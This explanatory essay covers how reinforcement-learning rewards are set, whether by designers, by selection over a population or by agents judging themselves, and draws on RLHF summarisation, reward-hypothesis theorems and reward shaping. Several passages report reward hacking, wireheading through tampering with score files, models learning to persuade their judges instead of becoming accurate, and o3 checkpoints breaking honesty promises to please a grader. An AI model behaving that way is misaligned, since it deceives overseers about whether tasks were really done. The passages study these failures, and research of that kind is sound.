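# Who sets the reward: designer-fixed objectives and learning agents that judge themselves

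## Rewards, objectives and who judges success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to earn higher scores in future. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play board games, control robots and, increasingly, write text and computer code. The mathematics works the same way whatever the score measures, so someone or something has to decide what earns a high score, and researchers disagree about who or what that should be.

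### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current *state* and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and learning means changing the policy. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed in this form.

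In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. The agent is the language model. The state is the post plus the summary so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. The model receives a single score for the whole summary after finishing it.

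An agent aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the *return*, the total from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.39. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. A summary does end, so Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1, and the final score counts in full for every word.

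Learning is hard when the score comes only at the end. In a forty-token summary, for example, it is unclear which token caused a bad score. The usual remedy is a *value function*, a learned forecast of the return from a given state. In the summariser, a separate neural network makes this forecast. Suppose it predicts a final score of 0.4 after six words and 0.9 after the seventh. Even before the summary is scored, this rise is evidence that the seventh word was a good choice, and training can make that word more likely in that context.

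The forecast itself improves in much the same way. In temporal-difference learning, the agent compares its old forecast V(s) with the reward r it has just received plus its forecast V(s′) for the new state:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves V(s) some way in the direction of the error δ. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, worth a reward of 1. The mouse expected no reward, so δ is 1. The value of the sound goes up, and from then on the sound predicts reward.

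An agent that uses a value function judges itself only in a limited sense, because the value function only forecasts future rewards. If the reward function is a bad one, even a perfect value function will only predict the scores that the bad reward function gives.

### From what the designers want to what the agent pursues

The *intended objective* of the summariser was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Deciding whether a summary does this takes human judgement, and the researchers could not judge enough summaries themselves, so they hired labellers to say which of two summaries was better. The *reward function*, the rule that turns what happened into a reward, then scored a summary by how strongly the labellers would prefer it.

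Labellers and researchers can want different things. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier, similar project, labellers were happy with summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the team trained the labellers closely, and the two groups agreed on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of the disagreement arose because they had not fully settled what counted as a good summary.

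The gap is more worrying where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers became no more accurate.

Training also needs far more scores than people can supply. The *grader* is whatever computes the reward in practice, and here it was another neural network, a "reward model", which learned from about 64,000 of the labellers' comparisons. For a post x and a summary y it outputs a number r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the labellers' choices through the formula

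P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

so that a lead of one point stands for a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the reward model imitated the labellers well but somewhat favoured longer summaries. The researchers had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

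Small errors like this grow when a policy is trained hard against the grader. The team trained several policies against an early version of the grader, each with a different amount of optimisation pressure, and asked labellers to judge the results. Light pressure improved the summaries, but under heavy pressure the grader's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Given a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, one over-optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In another summary, it wrote that a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge.

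*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward function without achieving the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* links it to the danger of optimising a learned stand-in for the true reward.

To hold the policy back, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the grader's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. A summary that has become much more likely loses points in proportion to β. One purpose of this penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of text that the grader was trained on. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that a stand-in for the true objective consists of both a scoring rule and a set of data. For example, a cow detector trained only on cows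 in grassy fields may miss a cow on sand, even if its scoring rule is sensible.

Within these limits, the method worked. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Whether a reward captures what the designer wants is a separate question from what the trained agent ends up pursuing. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that there is no reason to assume the agent comes to value the reward itself. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored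 it and went to the old spot.

Three summarisers might write the same words on the training posts for different reasons. One tries to inform the reader, another tries to please the grader, and the third follows a set of habits, such as restating the poster's question and running close to the length limit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting the motivations of AI systems, argues that such differences matter because they are invisible in training but lead to very different behaviour in deployment.

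*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents, so that the copies held opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model is reward-seeking, each copy should do what it believes the grader rewards, whereas if the model follows the developers' wishes, both copies should do what the developers want. In one task the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the job. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40%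 and 24%.

The results show that a trained model's beliefs about the grader can lead it to act against its developers' wishes, more so late in the run than early. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results are not measurements of a released product. They also do not refute the essay about cognitive grooves, because the test cannot show whether a model pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

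### Where the critic sits

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent that sends actions and an environment that returns states and rewards. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) places a *critic*, the component that turns states into reward signals, in the environment box. This is about right for the summariser, because its critic is the reward model and the summariser can interact with it only by sending it summaries.

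*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls the same diagram "seriously misleading" when applied to an animal. A mouse's world contains cheese rather than numerical rewards, and the mouse's own nervous system turns the cheese into a reward signal whose strength depends on the state of its body. Singh and colleagues therefore draw one box inside another. The outer box is the organism, which contains the learner and an internal environment that includes the critic. The "agent" of the theory is then only the part of the mouse that learns from reward, and all rewards come from inside the animal.

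Barto also describes an *adaptive critic*, which is another name for the value function. Unlike the critic that supplies the reward, it sits inside the agent. The two are especially easy to confuse in the summariser, because the value network started as a copy of the reward model. It was then trained to predict the scores that the reward model continued to produce.

By convention, whatever an agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. A critic can therefore be in the same body or on the same computer as the agent and still be outside it. A mouse, for example, cannot simply decide that cheese is unrewarding. *Wireheading* occurs when the boundary between agent and environment fails, and the agent raises its reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. For example, a summariser with write access to the file of scores could raise its scores without summarising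 anything.

Wireheading also raises a puzzle about people. In the standard theory, the reward signal is both what the agent learns from and what it tries to maximise. If this were true of human reward signals, de Font-Reaulx argues, the best life would be spent pressing a button that sets them off, yet people treat behaviour of that kind, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological. De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about another quantity, which the mind tries to maximise. People could then discount a manufactured signal after learning its source, as they can with an optical illusion. This is more a philosophical proposal than a finding, and de Font-Reaulx acknowledges that if the signal misleads systematically, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating, learning from it may not lead to the right target.

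No designer wrote the critic that judges a mouse's success. Organisms have no reward function given by nature, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so evolution must have led to preferences of some kind. Singh and colleagues distinguish an animal's reward from its fitness.

### What "evaluating its own objective" can mean

A critic can be inside an animal yet beyond its control, so it is not obvious what an agent would need in order to evaluate its own objective. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on theories of living things as self-maintaining systems, asks whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside. An agent might also be able to change its ultimate goal. These are three different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

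In *self-assessment*, an agent scores its own performance against a criterion someone else supplied. The summariser would do this if the researchers gave it the labellers' instructions and had it grade its own drafts.

With a *self-set criterion*, the agent also produces the standard, such as a goal, a rubric or a reward function. The summariser might write its own checklist of what a good summary of this particular post must contain. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that separates writing rubrics from applying them by assigning the two jobs to different models. The agent succeeded on 72.26% of tasks on average when it did both jobs. The figure was 71.41% when Kimi, a much stronger outside model, wrote the rubrics and the agent applied them, and 73.10% when Kimi did both. The agent's shortfall against Kimi was within the noise between runs. After training in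 rubric-writing, the agent's success rate was 1.74 percentage points higher than when Kimi did both jobs. But that training used comparisons between verified successes and failures, so the agent did not have the final say on whether it had succeeded.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds that improves by practising on its own. One component built on the company's Gemini model sets the tasks, and another scores the attempts against a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent is hard to classify because "the agent" can mean the whole system or only the policy being trained. The whole system evaluates itself, but the policy gets both its tasks and its scores from outside, much as the part of the mouse that learns does.

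*Revision of the final objective* goes further than either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents whose actions affect the world and can also choose the agent's next policy or its next utility function, which measures how good outcomes are. A summariser that rewrites its policy changes how it writes summaries, while one that rewrites its utility function might aim to keep readers scrolling instead of informing them. According to the paper, certain pitfalls arise only when the utility function can be changed. An agent can update its value function or draft a new rubric without revising its final objective.

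Researchers disagree about who should set an agent's reward. Some would leave it to designers, and others to a selection process that tries many reward functions and keeps those whose agents do best. Some would let agents judge their own success, and others would have agents stay uncertain about the objective and learn it from the people they serve. The disputed questions are whether a reward fixed from outside keeps an agent on its intended task, whether an agent's judgment of itself gives it any new information, whether an agent that grades itself will inflate the grade, and whether any agent can judge its final objective.

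## The view that designers should fix the reward

In most reinforcement learning, as with the summariser, people choose the reward before training starts and the agent has no say in it. The best argument for this is that other people can check a fixed criterion. They can read it, run it on examples and argue about it. If it gives a high score to a bad outcome, someone can find the faulty term, change it and train again, and it is clear who is responsible for doing so. All of this is harder with an agent that revises its own standard of success. When such an agent's behaviour changes, an observer may be unable to tell whether it has got better at the old task or switched to a new one.

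Designers also often know what success looks like without knowing how to achieve it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the board game Go from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences, although its reward contained nothing about openings.

Silver and colleagues go further and conjecture that almost any reward could produce general intelligence in a rich enough environment. Their example is an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues present this as support for reward maximisation. But if they are right, an agent can become very capable without acquiring sensible goals,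 which is a good reason for somebody accountable to choose the goals.

All this assumes that a reward can express what designers want, and that designers can manage to write it.

### When a goal can become a reward

The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true.

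Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the histories it tends to produce are always the preferred ones. A *Markov* reward depends only on the most recent step. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step, can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

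- *Completeness*: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally counts as a judgement, but having no view does not.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides does not change a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
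- *Continuity*: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighted coin that pays apple or chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four axioms already guarantee a utility u for every history. A designer could turn it into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility since the step before. But working out that payment may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because with it the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

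u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the learning loop, unrolled by one step. If the same step comes before two different histories, r(t) cancels:

u(t·h₁) − u(t·h₂) = γ(t)[u(h₁) − u(h₂)]

Since γ(t) is never negative, nothing the agent does first can reverse the designer's preference about what should come next.

So far, the party with the preferences has also been the one observing the history. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of *subjective goals*. Usually, though, a designer and an agent observe different things. The designer of a warehouse robot might watch through ceiling cameras while the robot sees only the shelf in front of it. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of *objective goals* and define the preferences over the designer's observations. The designer computes the reward from those observations, applies the discount, and sends the robot the resulting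 numbers. A suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy the same five axioms.

This supports the designer's side, because the criterion can depend on evidence that the agent never sees. However, the result only proves existence, and a robot that cannot see why it lost points may still struggle to learn from the penalty.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier started from behaviour instead of histories and reached a less comfortable result, that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In their setup, a designer, Alice, can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward function. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies as great, good or terrible, or a ranking of trajectories, which are particular courses of events. To rank trajectories,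 for example, Alice might ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a halfway point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that all three kinds include tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Two states are enough to show why. Suppose a robot patrols two corridors in turn, for ever, and in each one keeps either left or right. Alice wants it to take the same action in both. Left in both corridors is fine and so is right in both, but switching sides is not. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" in one corridor turns one task into the other.)

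Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. Every lap is the same, so comparing policies over one lap is enough. If both consistent policies are optimal, they earn the same amount V:

L₁ + γL₂ = R₁ + γR₂ = V

Now add up what the two inconsistent policies earn:

(L₁ + γR₂) + (R₁ + γL₂) = 2V

The two inconsistent policies always earn the same total as the two consistent ones, which earn V each. Neither inconsistent policy can earn more than V, the best available, so each earns exactly V, and the robot that switches sides does as well as the one that does not. Alice could ask only that both consistent policies beat both inconsistent ones, but the equal totals rule that out too.

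The reward for keeping left in the second corridor has to be the same whatever the robot did in the first. But Alice wants the robot to keep left in the second corridor if it kept left in the first, and right if it kept right. The fifth axiom rules out this kind of reversal in preference.

In practice, Alice has two easy fixes. She can reward keeping left everywhere, which makes the robot consistent and means she gives up only her neutrality between left and right. Or she can add the robot's last choice to the state and reward the robot for matching that choice. Bowling and colleagues note that follow-up work by Abel's group resolves the example by constructing a richer state. So the corridor problem comes more from leaving relevant facts out of the state than from reward itself.

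Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers do not pick their tasks at random, so these shares are weak evidence about real projects.

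Two other results in the paper matter more to a working designer. The first is an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a full description of the environment, returns a reward function that captures the task or reports that none exists. Alice can run it before any training. The second is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore can't be sure of her reward unless she knows which environment Bob will work in, and designers of general-purpose systems rarely know that.

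### How designers write rewards

AlphaZero's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. If the outcome is easy to recognise, a designer can get little wrong with a sparse reward. Language models get a similar signal on problems with checkable answers. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, an automatic verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. No program can check a summary this way, so designers use a reward model instead. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still gives the summariser's formula as the standard objective.

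Many tasks have several measurable parts. A self-driving taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a procedure for such cases. The designer first breaks a plain-language description of the task into basic objectives and finds measurable outcomes for them, then picks a small subset of those outcomes that is easy to measure as the terms of the reward. Finally, people say which of two trajectories they prefer, and an algorithm uses their answers to set the weights. The algorithm chooses each pair to narrow down the weights efficiently. The resulting reward is a weighted sum, so if the taxi drives too fast, anyone can look up the weight on safety. This isn't possible with a reward model made of millions of learned parameters.

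*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual process of designing a reward as trial and error guided by intuition, in which every revision means training an agent again. Designers can therefore correct a fixed reward, but each correction can take a lot of time and compute.

Even a reward that looks obviously right can be slightly off. Abel and colleagues tested the usual reward of +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a fire, in a small grid where the agent slipped 35% of the time. They had marked two policies as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Agents trained on the usual reward came close to these policies but didn't quite match them. Agents trained on a reward computed from the acceptable policies quickly learned one of them.

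Designers now also have language models write reward functions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the rewards from two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, can change which policy is best if the language model misunderstands the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) singles out bonuses given at every step. If a robot gets a small reward for each moment it holds a cup, it may collect more reward by never putting the cup down.

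### Giving hints without changing the goal

An agent learns nothing from a sparse reward until it first succeeds, which can take a very long time. Designers therefore add *shaping* terms, which are extra rewards for progress. Careless shaping changes the task. For example, an agent rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in loops and collect the reward repeatedly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives a human example, in which a runner preparing for a marathon decides to reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for slowing down, she earns the most reward by alternating between slower and faster days.

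Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising each state is, and adds to the reward at every step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

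Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's policy does not affect where the episode starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a door, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to minus the number of steps remaining. It earns +1 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step away. In total, walking in a circle earns 0 and every route to the door earns 5. The robot still gets hints early, when they are most useful.

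Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best, so designers can let a fallible model estimate it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) combines a bonus for success with a potential supplied by a language model, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that also processes images.

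The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. If episodes can end in different states, each of those states needs a potential of zero, or some endings will carry a hidden bonus. The reasoning paper with the 0-or-1 verifier adds a learned bonus for the quality of the reasoning and derives it as a difference of potentials. But the differences add up to the bonus of the finished answer instead of cancelling, so two correct answers can earn different totals. That may be what the designers want, but it changes the objective.

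Sources disagree about potentials that change during training. The paper on vision-language models says that the guarantee still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to a changing one. Both could be right, because the terms still cancel if the value added on entering a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it, but not if the designer re-estimates the state's value in between.

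Real training also differs from the setting the theorem assumes. *TACO* (2026) uses shaping to teach language models to use tools, crediting each tool call with how much it improves the expected outcome. The paper includes the cancellation proof but treats it as an argument that the method is sound, not as a guarantee, because the training algorithm normalises rewards across groups of attempts. The theorem also concerns only the best policy, so shaping can still affect which imperfect policy an agent has when training stops.

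### Whether one number can hold every goal

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think constrain the field, though they concede that it is hardly a dogma. They object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether it ought to. The camps overlap a good deal. David Abel also helped to prove the five-axiom theorem, and *Reward is enough* shares two authors with the paper about Alice and Bob.

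They start with completeness, which requires a reward function to put a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and likewise happiness and justice. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values cannot be compared unless someone says in what respect, much as a stick is not "greater" than a billiard ball until someone specifies length or mass.

Independence is also open to doubt, and the classic case against it is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Yet the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options.

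Limits on resource use cause the same difficulty. Suppose a taxi may use at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. A normal trip uses 10 units and scores 1 for speed, a fast trip uses 12 and scores 3, and a slow trip uses 8 and scores 0. If every trip must be the same kind, normal is better than fast, because fast trips break the limit. If half the trips are slow, fast is better than normal for the other half, because the average energy use stays at 10 and the average score is 1.5 instead of 0.5. This reversal violates independence, though a taxi firm would find it reasonable.

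The designer could try subtracting points for energy use instead. At a penalty of 0.75 points per unit, fast and slow trips score the same, so the reward gives the taxi no reason to alternate between them. At any other penalty, the taxi always makes the same kind of trip. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that Markov rewards cannot express certain classes of task, including some with several objectives, some that involve risk aversion, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

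Silver and colleagues disagree with much of this. They hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They add that it can also represent human feedback, which lets designers pursue goals as vague as "I'll know it when I see it".

The two sides partly mean different things by risk. A designer who wants a cautious trading agent can make the second million worth less than the first. This obeys the axioms, provided the state records how much the agent has already made. Now suppose the designer instead penalizes the variance of the total, and an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent should take whichever number it did not get the first time, so that the total is always 1. It cannot learn this from a Markov reward if its state leaves out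 the first number. Bowling and colleagues reply that the designer can add that number to the state. Adding the energy left in the budget to the taxi's state solves the taxi problem in the same way. But these additions make the state larger, and somebody has to work out in advance what belongs in it.

Defenders also have a practical argument. Silver and colleagues say that solutions to specialised problems, such as those with several objectives, do not usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Abel and Ho, who want other ways of expressing goals, acknowledge that Markov rewards suit the field's most efficient planning methods and that some alternatives are harder to compute with. Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports a discussion in which Michael DeWeese argued that brains already use something like a common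 currency, and that apparent violations of the axioms may only reflect the shortcuts of a limited brain. Abel replied that it is worth knowing what the reward view commits us to, whether or not we accept it.

Completeness is the hardest of the axioms to work around, because adding facts to the state does not make two values comparable. But an agent still has to act, so a planning system choosing between a faster road and a quieter neighbourhood will put one ahead of the other whether or not anyone wrote down an exchange rate. A fixed reward at least puts the rate in writing, so residents can object to it. Chang's point still holds, because the rate may be arbitrary, and an arbitrary rate looks just as exact as one the designers had good reasons for.

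## The view that rewards should be found by selection over a population

A program can automate the designer's trial and error and repeat it thousands of times. It gives different agents different rewards, lets each one learn, and keeps the rewards whose agents did best. The argument for this is that a reward is meant to help a particular agent learn, and it is hard to predict which reward will do that well. An agent rewarded directly for reaching the designer's goal may learn poorly, yet learn well from a reward for something the designer doesn't care about.

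The idea has roots in simulations of artificial life. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that each inherited two neural networks. One network chose actions and changed with experience. The other evaluated the creature's situation and stayed the same for life, so only reproduction with mutation could improve it. A creature with a bad evaluation network would learn bad habits, however well it learned. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued more generally that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way to tell which results are good for it. Pain is one example, because many injuries hurt and animals tend to avoid what hurts. Batali and Grundy argued that such a "motivation system" has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

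Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman had no general theory and evolved something closer to a value function than to a reward function. Singh's group proposed a general theory in 2009.

### The optimal reward problem

Three things stay fixed in the problem that Singh and colleagues define. One is the agent A, meaning the whole learner except for its reward. Another is a distribution P over the environments in which the agent should do well. The last is a *fitness function* F, which looks at an agent's entire life and gives it a single score. Only the reward function r varies, within some set R of candidates, and the *optimal reward* is

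r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), E⟩} [F(h)]

Here ⟨A(r), E⟩ is agent A learning from reward r in environment E, and h is the history of the agent's lifetime. To estimate how good a reward is, a program draws an environment at random, runs an untrained agent in it for a full lifetime and records the fitness. It averages the fitness over many such runs, then repeats the process for the next reward. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average.

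The optimal reward never produces less fitness than a reward equal to fitness itself, because R includes that reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), explain that it should produce more when the learner is limited. Real learners have short lives and poor senses, and some make false assumptions about the world. An ideal learner, with unlimited time and full information, would gain nothing from any other reward, since it would eventually find the behaviour with the highest fitness. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people. Wanting things like food and sex, as well as descendants, gives people an evolutionary advantage because they don't fully understand the world. Someone who did would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible.

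### Why an agent should dislike thirst

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world of 6 by 6 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water. These locations vary between worlds but stay fixed throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. After eating, the agent is full for one step before becoming hungry again. After drinking, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and it cannot eat while thirsty.

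Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is fed. Water adds nothing to it.

The candidate rewards could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. No candidate could refer to a place. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, and this one won:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
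| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top two rows matter most. They differ by 0.04, which amounts to a small penalty for every step spent thirsty. (The bottom two rows seem to favour thirst, but Singh and colleagues set them aside because the agent is so rarely fed.)

The penalty helps because drinking then raises the agent's reward on the next step, so the agent soon learns to go to the water. Without the penalty, the agent is rewarded only for eating, and a drink leads to reward only if the agent then crosses the grid and eats before it is thirsty again. An agent that is still wandering at random seldom manages this, so it has few successes from which to learn the value of water.

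A large thirst penalty discourages the agent from leaving the water. Suppose a trip to the food adds ten thirsty steps and ends in one meal, worth about 0.5. At a penalty of 0.04 per step, thirst subtracts 0.4 from the total reward, so the trip is worthwhile. At 0.1 it subtracts 1, and the agent gets more reward by staying where it can drink. Singh and colleagues found that some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the winning reward did, but those agents ate too little. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the penalty had to fall within a narrow range, with the best results at 0.04.

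The negative numbers in the top two rows probably help as well. An agent that has just started learning estimates the value of every action at roughly zero. If hunger carries a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. Giving zero for hunger and a positive reward for being fed is the most literal translation of the fitness function, but it doesn't encourage exploration in this way, and it did very poorly.

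The winning reward contained only what was true in all of these worlds, namely that thirst gets in the way of eating. Each agent still had to find the food and water for itself, and it stored what it learned in its value function. Agents eventually walked back and forth between the food and the water.

### Boxes and worms

In a second experiment, the same grid held two boxes with food inside. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards still gave a hungry agent slightly more reward whenever a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which looks like play, and were ready when the food arrived. Agents with the best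 fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes then.

Singh and colleagues added a harsher test in 2010. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't see until it reaches it. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that wrongly assumes its present observation tells it everything relevant, so the model predicts worms in places where the bird has found them before. The best reward paid a little for eating and much more for doing things the bird had not done recently in the same spot. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the results were:

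| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

A bird that earned reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it got stuck. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under this bird's faulty model was a bad one. The winning reward compensated for the faulty model by permanently changing what the bird tried to do.

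The optimal reward therefore also depends on the learner. A bird that could remember which corridors it had just searched would need the bonus less, and the bonus might even distract it. Singh and colleagues still think designers should follow the textbook advice to use rewards to specify what they want, not how to get it, at least when writing rewards by hand. But they argue that an extensive search can find rewards that safely break this rule.

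### Learning a reward by gradient

Trying every candidate is possible when a reward consists of four numbers, but impractical when it is a neural network with thousands of them. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) introduced a way to improve such a reward a little at a time while the agent learns. They call the reward that defines the task *extrinsic* and the learned reward added to it *intrinsic*. The extrinsic reward acts as the fitness function and never changes.

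Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy and η for those that determine the intrinsic reward. Each round has two updates:

θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J^{ex+in}(θ)

η′ = η + β∇_η J^{ex}(θ′)

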